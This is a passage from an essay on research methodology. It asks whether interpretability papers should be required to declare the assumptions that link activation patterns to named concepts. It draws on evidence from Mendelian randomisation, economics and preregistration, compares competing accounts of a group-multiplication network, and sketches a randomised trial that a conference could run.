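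The label "COVID-19" is also inaccurate, because the variants measure liability to COVID-19, a mixture of traits that exists whether or not the virus does. Using that label is much like calling the refund direction "anger". Some authors avoided the mistake by writing "genetic liability to COVID-19" and limiting their claims to that.

Chen and colleagues' success is evidence for the third route, in which later researchers know what to test. It is weaker evidence for declarations, because they knew the assumption from the general theory of the method and didn't need the papers to state it. Only one of the 51 studies published after STROBE-MR included the completed checklist. A declaration might add more in interpretability, where researchers can't look up the linking assumption for somebody else's "deception" direction in a textbook.

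#### Correct statements of bad assumptions

Burgess and colleagues write that even when authors follow the STROBE-MR guidelines exactly, "the whole study may be completely useless". For example, if someone found genetic variants that predict chopstick use in a Western population, the relevance assumption would hold, and the author could state the other two assumptions perfectly. But those two would almost certainly be false, because the variants would reflect people's social or demographic background rather than any biological effect on chopstick use. Burgess and colleagues make similar objections to studies of air pollution and gut bacteria, and they think editors could reject many such papers after reading the abstract, or even the title.

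Researchers can test a stated assumption by using it to make a prediction, as research on alcohol shows. If certain genetic variants affect disease only through drinking, an assumption called the exclusion restriction, they should have no effect in people who hardly drink. East Asian women drink much less than East Asian men, so researchers compared the two. The variants were associated with oesophageal cancer and blood pressure in men but not in women. The same associations could easily have appeared in women, which would have cast doubt on the assumption. This one example doesn't show how often authors test their assumptions this way.

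#### The flood

STROBE-MR may have done some good, but an enormous rise in bad papers began soon after it appeared. In *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025) count just over 6,500 Mendelian randomisation studies in 2024, and say the number had almost doubled each year since 2022. In *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) report that such papers rose from 3.1 per cent of submissions to the *European Journal of Epidemiology* in 2020 to 13 per cent in 2024. They also looked through about a hundred of the most recent papers and found that the large majority showed signs of low quality, such as an arbitrary choice of variables, clear errors of method or no use of STROBE-MR. This was an informal inspection by people who were already worried, so the result shouldn't be treated as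 a measured rate.

The causes have little to do with reporting. Anyone can download the genetic data, free software runs the analysis in minutes, and many researchers are under heavy pressure to publish. Companies known as paper mills sell manuscripts to those who can't produce their own. Hemani and colleagues say the software reduces simple errors but also makes it trivial to run a nonsensical analysis that looks technically valid. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025) repeats the complaint that such papers link variants to diseases without explaining the reasoning or the biology.

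The flood of papers shows that a field can agree on its assumptions, publish them and still fail to control the quality of its literature. These papers would probably have appeared without STROBE-MR, so they don't show that it backfired. Nor do they show that it failed where editors enforced it. But when a standard list gives every paper the same three assumptions, a paper mill can paste in the same paragraph as easily as anyone else.

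#### What editors did about it

The *European Journal of Epidemiology* now requires a completed STROBE-MR checklist before it will send a Mendelian randomisation paper for review. Hemani and colleagues concede that authors can game this, but say that comparing the checklist with the paper will often reveal serious problems. They find one item especially useful, in which authors discuss whether the genetic variant changes the exposure in a way equivalent to the intervention readers care about. For example, carrying a variant that slightly reduces drinking for life may not be equivalent to giving up alcohol at fifty. An author who has chosen variables from a menu will struggle to discuss this sensibly, because the answer depends on the exposure.

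Since April 2024, staff at *PLOS One* have compared checklists with manuscripts for Mendelian randomisation studies, which nobody at the journal did during the 2015 ARRIVE trial. Acceptances fell, and staff soon issued nearly all of the rejections, which academic editors had previously issued. This is the best evidence in the field that reviewers and editors can use stated assumptions to stop bad papers, but it isn't very strong. Staff also reject papers that ask an old question without saying what they add, or that don't confirm their finding in a second dataset, and Pruller and colleagues can't separate the checklist's effect from that of these other criteria. They also don't measure whether the papers that get through are more often right.

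Hemani and colleagues describe studies that used new "non-linear" versions of the method, which estimate whether an exposure has different effects at low and high levels. The studies appeared in high-status journals and reached clinical guidelines before other researchers found important flaws in the methods and the journals retracted the papers. Fergus Hamilton and colleagues, for instance, applied these methods to age and sex, which no exposure in adult life can change, and still found apparent effects. We can't tell from this episode whether a written assumption helped researchers correct the record.

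### Economics

Economists have been naming their assumptions for longer, and Lin and Liu take them as the model. An economist who claims that a policy caused something is expected to name an identification strategy, which is the reason for thinking that the comparison isolates the policy's effect. Four are especially common:

- A randomised controlled trial assigns the policy by chance.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel.
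- An instrumental variable shifts the exposure but affects the outcome in no other way. Mendelian randomisation is an example.
- Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as a pass mark.

In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer used a language model to analyse more than 44,000 working papers. The share of claims backed by a causal inference method rose from roughly 4 per cent in 1990 to nearly 28 per cent in 2020. An author can name a method without defending its assumptions, so this rise doesn't show that more authors defended theirs.

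In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) looked for signs of selective reporting in papers that use these four methods, drawing on over 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading journals. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Without selective reporting, ratios of 2.0 should not be much more common than ratios of 1.9. If the journals contain far more of them, then either researchers tried different analyses until one reached the threshold (p-hacking), or papers that fell short didn't get published.

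The problem varied greatly by method. It was particularly bad for instrumental variables and a lesser concern for difference-in-differences. An earlier version of *Methods Matter*, based on 13,440 tests from 2015 alone, estimated that almost 25 per cent of claims of marginally significant results using instrumental variables were misleading. In the 2020 version, Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that the top five journals were different, that the problem was easing over time, or that the "revise and resubmit" process reduced it.

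That last result suggests that peer review in economics doesn't remove selectively reported results, even though referees are famously demanding and authors often spend years answering them. Naming a strategy evidently doesn't stop authors from choosing among analyses either. It may still be useful, because selective reporting is a different fault from a false identification assumption. Brodeur and colleagues also didn't compare these papers with papers that name no strategy, which might be worse.

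Evidence from economics better supports the idea that later researchers benefit. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger estimated the effect of schooling on earnings using people's quarter of birth. American pupils born early in the year reached the legal leaving age after slightly less schooling. The estimate depended on the assumption that season of birth had no other connection with earnings, which was clear enough for others to challenge. Twenty-two years later, in 2013, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that winter births are more common among mothers who are teenagers, unmarried or without a high-school diploma, all of which could affect a child's later earnings. Because the assumption was clear, readers could see how this finding affected the original claim.

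A good critic can sometimes work out how an assumption could fail even when the paper never states it, as Makelov and colleagues did with Wang and colleagues' assumption about parallel routes. If Wang and colleagues had stated the assumption, Makelov and colleagues might have seen this sooner, or the consequences might have been clearer to readers.

### Rules that bind authors in advance

All of these authors could choose what to write after they had seen their results. Researchers who register a study, by contrast, publicly record their primary outcome before it begins. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. A significant benefit on the primary outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on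 (8 per cent), when the trials were registered.

Twelve of those 25 trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, some of their authors might well have presented that measure as the main one. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved between the two periods being compared, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But the fall from 57 to 8 per cent is far larger than any improvement in the studies of disclosure.

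For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the study, whatever the results, before the researchers collect their data. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

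A little arithmetic shows why 96 per cent is hard to believe. Let q be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a true effect. With the usual 5 per cent rate of false positives,

expected share of positive results = q × power + (1 − q) × 0.05

If 70 per cent of hypotheses were true and studies had 80 per cent power, which is generous for psychology, about 58 per cent of tests would give positive results. The published rate is 96 per cent, which would require 96 per cent power even if every hypothesis were true.

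Scheel and colleagues couldn't assign authors to a format at random, and the two groups of papers differed. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers often choose to replicate findings they doubt. Half of the 30 that tested something new supported their hypothesis, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. Authors may also reserve Registered Reports for their riskier ideas. The lower rate of positive results is probably a sign that more of the results are true, but it doesn't measure that directly.

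Both comparisons mostly concern effects on authors. The rules prevent authors from changing the question, or at least record when they do, whereas a declaration is supposed to encourage authors to correct themselves. Registered Reports also involve reviewers while an objection can still change the experiment, but Scheel and colleagues can't say how much of the gap is due to this earlier review.

Neither rule would have caught a wrong name for the direction. The researchers at the company could have registered the plan to steer along the "anger" direction and count handovers, followed it exactly and published the same mistake. The evidence supports committing to a plan before the results are known, and this could make a linking assumption more reliable only if the plan included it.

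### A paper about rigour that broke its own rules

In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published a study that seemed to show directly that rigorous practices produce reliable findings. One team member told UC Santa Barbara's news service that it was "an existence proof". Laboratories at four American universities had spent six years discovering 16 new effects in the social and behavioural sciences and replicating them, using preregistration, large samples and careful copying of one another's methods. About 86 per cent of the replications succeeded, a very high rate for the field.

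*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had written a critique, and the journal had investigated for more than seven months, according to Jessica Hullman (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The paper stated that the authors had preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered those behind the claim in its title. The notice, quoted more fully in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), also lists misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The project began as a study of why effects seem to shrink when researchers repeat studies. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but they disputed the other concerns.

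The retraction doesn't show that preregistration or large samples are ineffective. Even if the paper had stood, it would have been weak evidence that they work. It had no comparison group of laboratories that discovered effects in the ordinary way, so the 16 effects may have been easy to replicate regardless.

The case is unusually clear evidence about the three routes. The authors included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration, but they didn't correct the statement before publication, and the reviewers didn't catch it. Bak-Coleman and Devezer caught it because they could compare the published claim with the project's dated plans.

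## Whether to require the declaration, and in what form

Nobody has shown that declarations make interpretability findings more reliable, so the main arguments for requiring them are about readers and other researchers. Readers can't assess a claim without knowing the assumption it depends on, and when authors leave the assumption out, other researchers spend a great deal of time working out what it was.

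### The argument from logic

Lin and Liu call disclosure a logical requirement of any causal claim, and say this holds however many papers fail to meet it. The same reasoning applies to linking assumptions, because a reader who has the measurements and the conclusion can't check the step between them without knowing the assumption that joins them.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate what such a reader is missing with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Every experiment similarly leaves a set of explanations that it can't distinguish, which they call an equivalence class. At the invented company, "anger" and "refund requests" were in the same class. A useful declaration lists the explanations in the experiment's equivalence class.

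This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify a rule by itself. A specialist can sometimes work out the assumption from the methods section, as Makelov and colleagues did with patching. Assumptions also rest on further assumptions, such as that the people who labelled the messages agreed on what anger is, and there is no logical point at which an author should stop listing them. Whether authors should state the assumption or readers should work it out is a practical question. A requirement makes sense if authors can state the assumption with far less effort than readers need to reconstruct it.

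### Three accounts of one network

The dispute that opens Lan and colleagues' call for auditing is a good test of the practical argument. It concerns a small network that learns to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement from the same set. (Mathematicians call a set with this kind of structure a group.) The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to name the combined one, ab. It has a single hidden layer, and mathematicians understand the task completely, so the network should be easy to explain.

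Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every rearrangement a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, which is a technical term and has nothing to do with representing a concept. On this account, the network

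1. converts a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c.

If c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The evidence looked strong, since two such representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the directions for the main ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

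Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every hidden neuron depended on one simple fact about each input rearrangement. A set of rearrangements that share such a fact is called a coset. For example, a neuron might track whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when the first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to some place k and the second moves it from k to place 5. Places 1 to 5 might have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts the object and subtracts the value of the place from which the second fills place 5. If both are place 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the object ends up in place 5. If the second rearrangement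 fills place 5 from place 4 instead, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the object ends up elsewhere. With enough neurons of this kind, a network can identify the combined rearrangement without multiplying the matrices in the first account.

Stander and colleagues thought most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted cosets equally well, and they couldn't replicate the rest. They also ran an experiment that seemed to favour cosets. The hidden layer normally sets negative totals to zero, so a neuron misses half the mismatches. When they replaced this step with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this drop. They wrote that understanding why the two analyses diverged had "required extensive effort".

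Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but neither explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the hidden layer's key step, and Stander and colleagues had left many of the weights unexplained. In Wu and colleagues' account, each matrix rearranges the vectors in a small, fixed set, and each neuron handles one pair of those vectors. Such a neuron shows both patterns that the earlier researchers had seen.

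The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the first and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 and 10² = 100 neurons, respectively.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. Trying every input gave the exact accuracy and took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. A proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against cosets, because they may have made overly pessimistic choices when turning the informal explanation into a proof. But when they repeated the earlier interventions on a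 network where the coset account could not be true, the results again appeared to support it, so those experiments were weaker evidence for cosets than they had seemed.

### What a declaration would have changed

Chughtai and colleagues listed their assumption, matrix multiplication, as step 2 of a numbered algorithm in their main text, so a rule that only required them to state it would have changed nothing.

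It might have helped if the rule had also required papers to state what remained untested. In the main group of neurons, ρ(ab) explained 11.3 per cent of the variation, compared with 39.6 per cent for ρ(a) and 37.1 per cent for ρ(b). Chughtai and colleagues had explained how the hidden layer multiplies matrices only for the one-dimensional case, where each matrix is a single number. They could have declared that nobody had yet shown how it multiplies four-by-four matrices. Stander and colleagues would then have known where to look first. The same requirement might have led them to check whether their interventions would have given different results if the coset account were false.

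Still, nobody could have named the right rival explanation in February 2023, because nobody had noticed the sets of vectors. Twenty months passed between the first paper and the third, and researchers probably needed much of that time to discover the structure. Declarations would probably have made the two accounts easier to compare, but they wouldn't have shown which was right. Lan and colleagues blame the confusion on inconsistent methods. That seems only partly right, because all three teams studied the same task with the same architecture, and the larger problem was that both early explanations were incomplete.

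The case gives the practical argument modest support. The benefit may be larger for concepts like "deception" because, unlike a matrix or a coset, they have no exact definition that anyone can check.

### Objections

The field may be too young for fixed standards. Lan and colleagues, who want guidelines eventually, say it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice and that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is. The group dispute supports their view. Anyone writing a template in the summer of 2023 would probably have relied on the matrix account, then the best available, and asked later authors which matrices their networks multiplied.

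That is a good reason not to prescribe tests or thresholds, but a much weaker one not to ask authors what their claim depends on, because their answers can change as the field does. Lan and colleagues themselves favour minimal requirements. One of their precedents is MIAME, a set of reporting rules for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Biologists published the rules in 2001, when microarrays were also a young technology.

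Boilerplate is harder to deal with. In Mendelian randomisation, a standard paragraph about assumptions has passed easily from one paper to the next, and a language model can now write one that mentions the correct layer and dataset. Such a paragraph could be worse than no declaration if reviewers mistake it for care. A conference can make boilerplate less useful by asking authors to name a rival explanation and a result that would have been different if it were true. Authors could still choose a rival that is easy to rule out, but a reviewer who reads "the direction might track message length" can at least ask why they didn't consider refunds.

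Some researchers would reject the premise and judge interpretability as engineering. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the matrix account, has since joined other colleagues in arguing for a pragmatic approach, which Joshi and colleagues summarise. Researchers choose a measurable task that would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge progress by how much better they do at it. This avoids relying on scores such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which can look good even when the features mean little. Useful results don't always need a settled theory. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and that steering can make a model refuse requests.

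They answer that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They want researchers to know in advance which condition to check and what failure to expect if that condition doesn't hold.

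Both sides have a point, and they conflict less than they seem to. If the company only wants to predict which messages its model will hand over, it can test the score on new messages and ignore what the score means. It has made no claim about anger, so it has nothing to declare. Joshi and colleagues go a little too far if they mean that only a theory of the internals could justify trusting the score on other data, because tests on many kinds of data are also evidence. But no company can test every situation, and the linking assumption matters again once a manager uses the score's name to decide where else it should work, such as for finding furious customers.

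A requirement could also discourage exploratory work. Stander and colleagues found cosets after "staring at the weights and activations" and noticing an odd histogram. If researchers had to list alternative explanations and the results that would refute their own before publishing such an observation, some observations would go unpublished, and others would appear with a hypothesis invented afterwards. To avoid this, the standard could let authors say that they are proposing a name, explain what suggested it, and state that they haven't tested alternatives. This takes only a few sentences, but it works only if reviewers don't penalize the admission. Demanding standards can sometimes help exploration too. Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand about half of their networks when their attempts to prove accuracy for those networks failed.

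The history of measurement suggests a deeper objection. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that the makers of early thermometers faced. To know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust. Scientists escaped by starting with a rough standard, using it to build a better instrument, and then using that instrument to correct the standard. On this view, nobody could have fixed the link between mercury and temperature in advance, and it may be just as unreasonable to ask today's researchers to do so for a direction and deception. They may even end up with a concept that has no name yet.

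Chang's history also shows why provisional assumptions are worth writing down. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. This test let him reject an instrument without knowing the true temperature. Interpretability researchers can apply the same test to probes trained on different datasets. If the probes disagree, the researchers revise the assumed link between the activations and the concept, and readers can see what changed because the original assumption was written down.

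Researchers can sometimes commit themselves to much more. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) studied why networks that learn to combine rearrangements memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones. They calculated, from the task alone, a 16-dimensional subspace where the network's embeddings (its stored list of numbers for each rearrangement) should end up. Before seeing any data, they registered five possible formulas for how the delay depends on the network's starting distance from that subspace. The formula they expected to fit best did so. When they fitted it only to runs whose starting point they had altered, it predicted a median of 63,158 training steps for ordinary runs, and the actual median was 64,050. The other four formulas missed by at least 29 per cent. This was possible because group theory supplied the target subspace, but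 no comparable theory predicts where a language model should represent sentiment.

Hu and colleagues raise a related difficulty about the order of research. They think researchers should treat even the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis and revisit it as evidence accumulates, so they describe their principles as recursive rather than "a static checklist". In one of their examples, the individual features of sparse autoencoders change from one training run to the next, while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. An author who had declared a link for one of those features would have committed to the wrong object.

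This objection is strong if authors complete the form once and nobody can amend it. But Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to state what operation a component is supposed to perform and derive predictions from it, which is much of what a declaration contains. A dated record of the previous hypothesis also makes a revision easier to follow. A conference could meet most of the objection by letting authors attach later versions of the declaration to the published paper.

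### Four designs

| Design | Who bears the cost | How authors could evade it | How anyone would judge compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Authors who follow it, and whoever keeps it current | By ignoring it | Nobody would |
| Checklist item | All authors, for a few minutes each | By answering "yes" and citing a general paragraph on limitations | Organisers confirm that there is an answer |
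| Required section, checked by reviewers | Authors, who write it and may run new tests, and reviewers | By copying standard text or choosing a feeble rival | Reviewers check for a named link, a rival and a relevant result, or an admission that there is none |
| Rule triggered by words such as "represents" | Authors who use the words, and whoever settles disputes about them | By using a different word | Software finds the words, then a person decides what they mean |

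Voluntary guidance takes the least work to introduce and can be revised quickly, which suits a young field, but it mostly reaches authors who would have been careful anyway. A checklist item reaches everyone, but the ARRIVE trial suggests that asking authors to fill in a form achieves little if nobody checks it.

The required section is the most likely to change what authors write, but it also takes the most time. If 500 papers each have three reviewers who spend 15 minutes each on the section, reviewing it takes 375 hours in total. Lin and Liu's coders often disagreed about disclosure, so reviewers should check only that the section's parts are present and specific to the paper.

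A rule triggered by words would catch the wrong papers, even though a computer could apply it. Chughtai and colleagues use "representation" throughout in its mathematical sense, and say so in a footnote. Stander and colleagues tend to write that neurons "implement" a circuit, which a search for "represents" would miss. Lin and Liu's rule, which depends on causal wording, has a similar gap, because an author could write "this score predicts anger" and still misname the score.

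A better trigger is naming a pattern of activations after a human concept, whatever verb the authors use. A person would have to decide doubtful cases, but authors could avoid the rule only by dropping the name. Of the four designs, a short required section with this trigger looks the most promising, although the evidence for this is indirect. A conference could test it before adopting it.

### A trial that a conference could run

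Before review begins, staff would identify the submissions that name a concept in this way and randomly assign them to two groups. Papers that share an author would go into the same group, so that nobody could apply what they learned from writing a declaration to a paper in the other group. One group would go through ordinary review. Authors in the other group would have a week to add a declaration and revise their claims, and reviewers would check that the declaration had all its required parts.

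Afterwards, scorers who don't know which group each paper was in would read the final version of every paper, including rejected ones, with the declarations removed. Leaving out rejected papers would make the groups hard to compare if the declaration affected which papers were accepted. Two scorers would decide whether each paper's evidence supports its main claim, including the concept it names, and a third would settle disagreements. The main outcome would be the share of papers whose main claim goes beyond the evidence.

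The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of papers needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share without declarations and p₂ the share with them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of the claims in their pilot could be read as stronger than the evidence, so 50 per cent is a reasonable guess for p₁, though they counted claims and looked at verbs. If declarations reduced the share to 35 per cent, then

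n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

and the trial would need 334 papers.

That assumes perfect scoring. If the final score were wrong for 15 per cent of papers, in either direction, the observed shares would be 50 and 39.5 per cent, and the smaller gap would raise the requirement to 348 papers per group. Two scorers making independent errors at that rate would agree about 75 per cent of the time. Lin and Liu's coders agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether an abstract substituted a metric for an assumption, so this error rate is realistic for a single scorer, and the third scorer should improve on it. Training the scorers first could reduce the number of papers needed by hundreds. If the true effect were only a fall from 50 to 45 per cent, the trial would need 1,561 papers per group even with perfect scoring, which probably means several conferences over several years.

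Better scores wouldn't prove that the findings are true, so the trial also needs replications. An independent team would take a random sample of papers from each group and test whether each name holds on new inputs. The team should choose the rival explanations itself, without seeing the declarations, so that it tests both groups in the same way. Nobody knows how many names would hold. If 50 per cent held without a declaration and 70 per cent held with one, the same formula gives 91 papers per group. At two weeks each, 182 replications would take one person seven years, so the organisers would need funding and several teams.

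The organisers should also record how many authors withdraw, how long the declarations take to write, and how broad the final claims are. An author can make a claim safer by narrowing it from "coffee" to "the token coff", which is an improvement when the evidence supports nothing broader. But if authors in the declaration group dropped every interesting claim, their papers would still score and replicate well, and the trial would look like a success.
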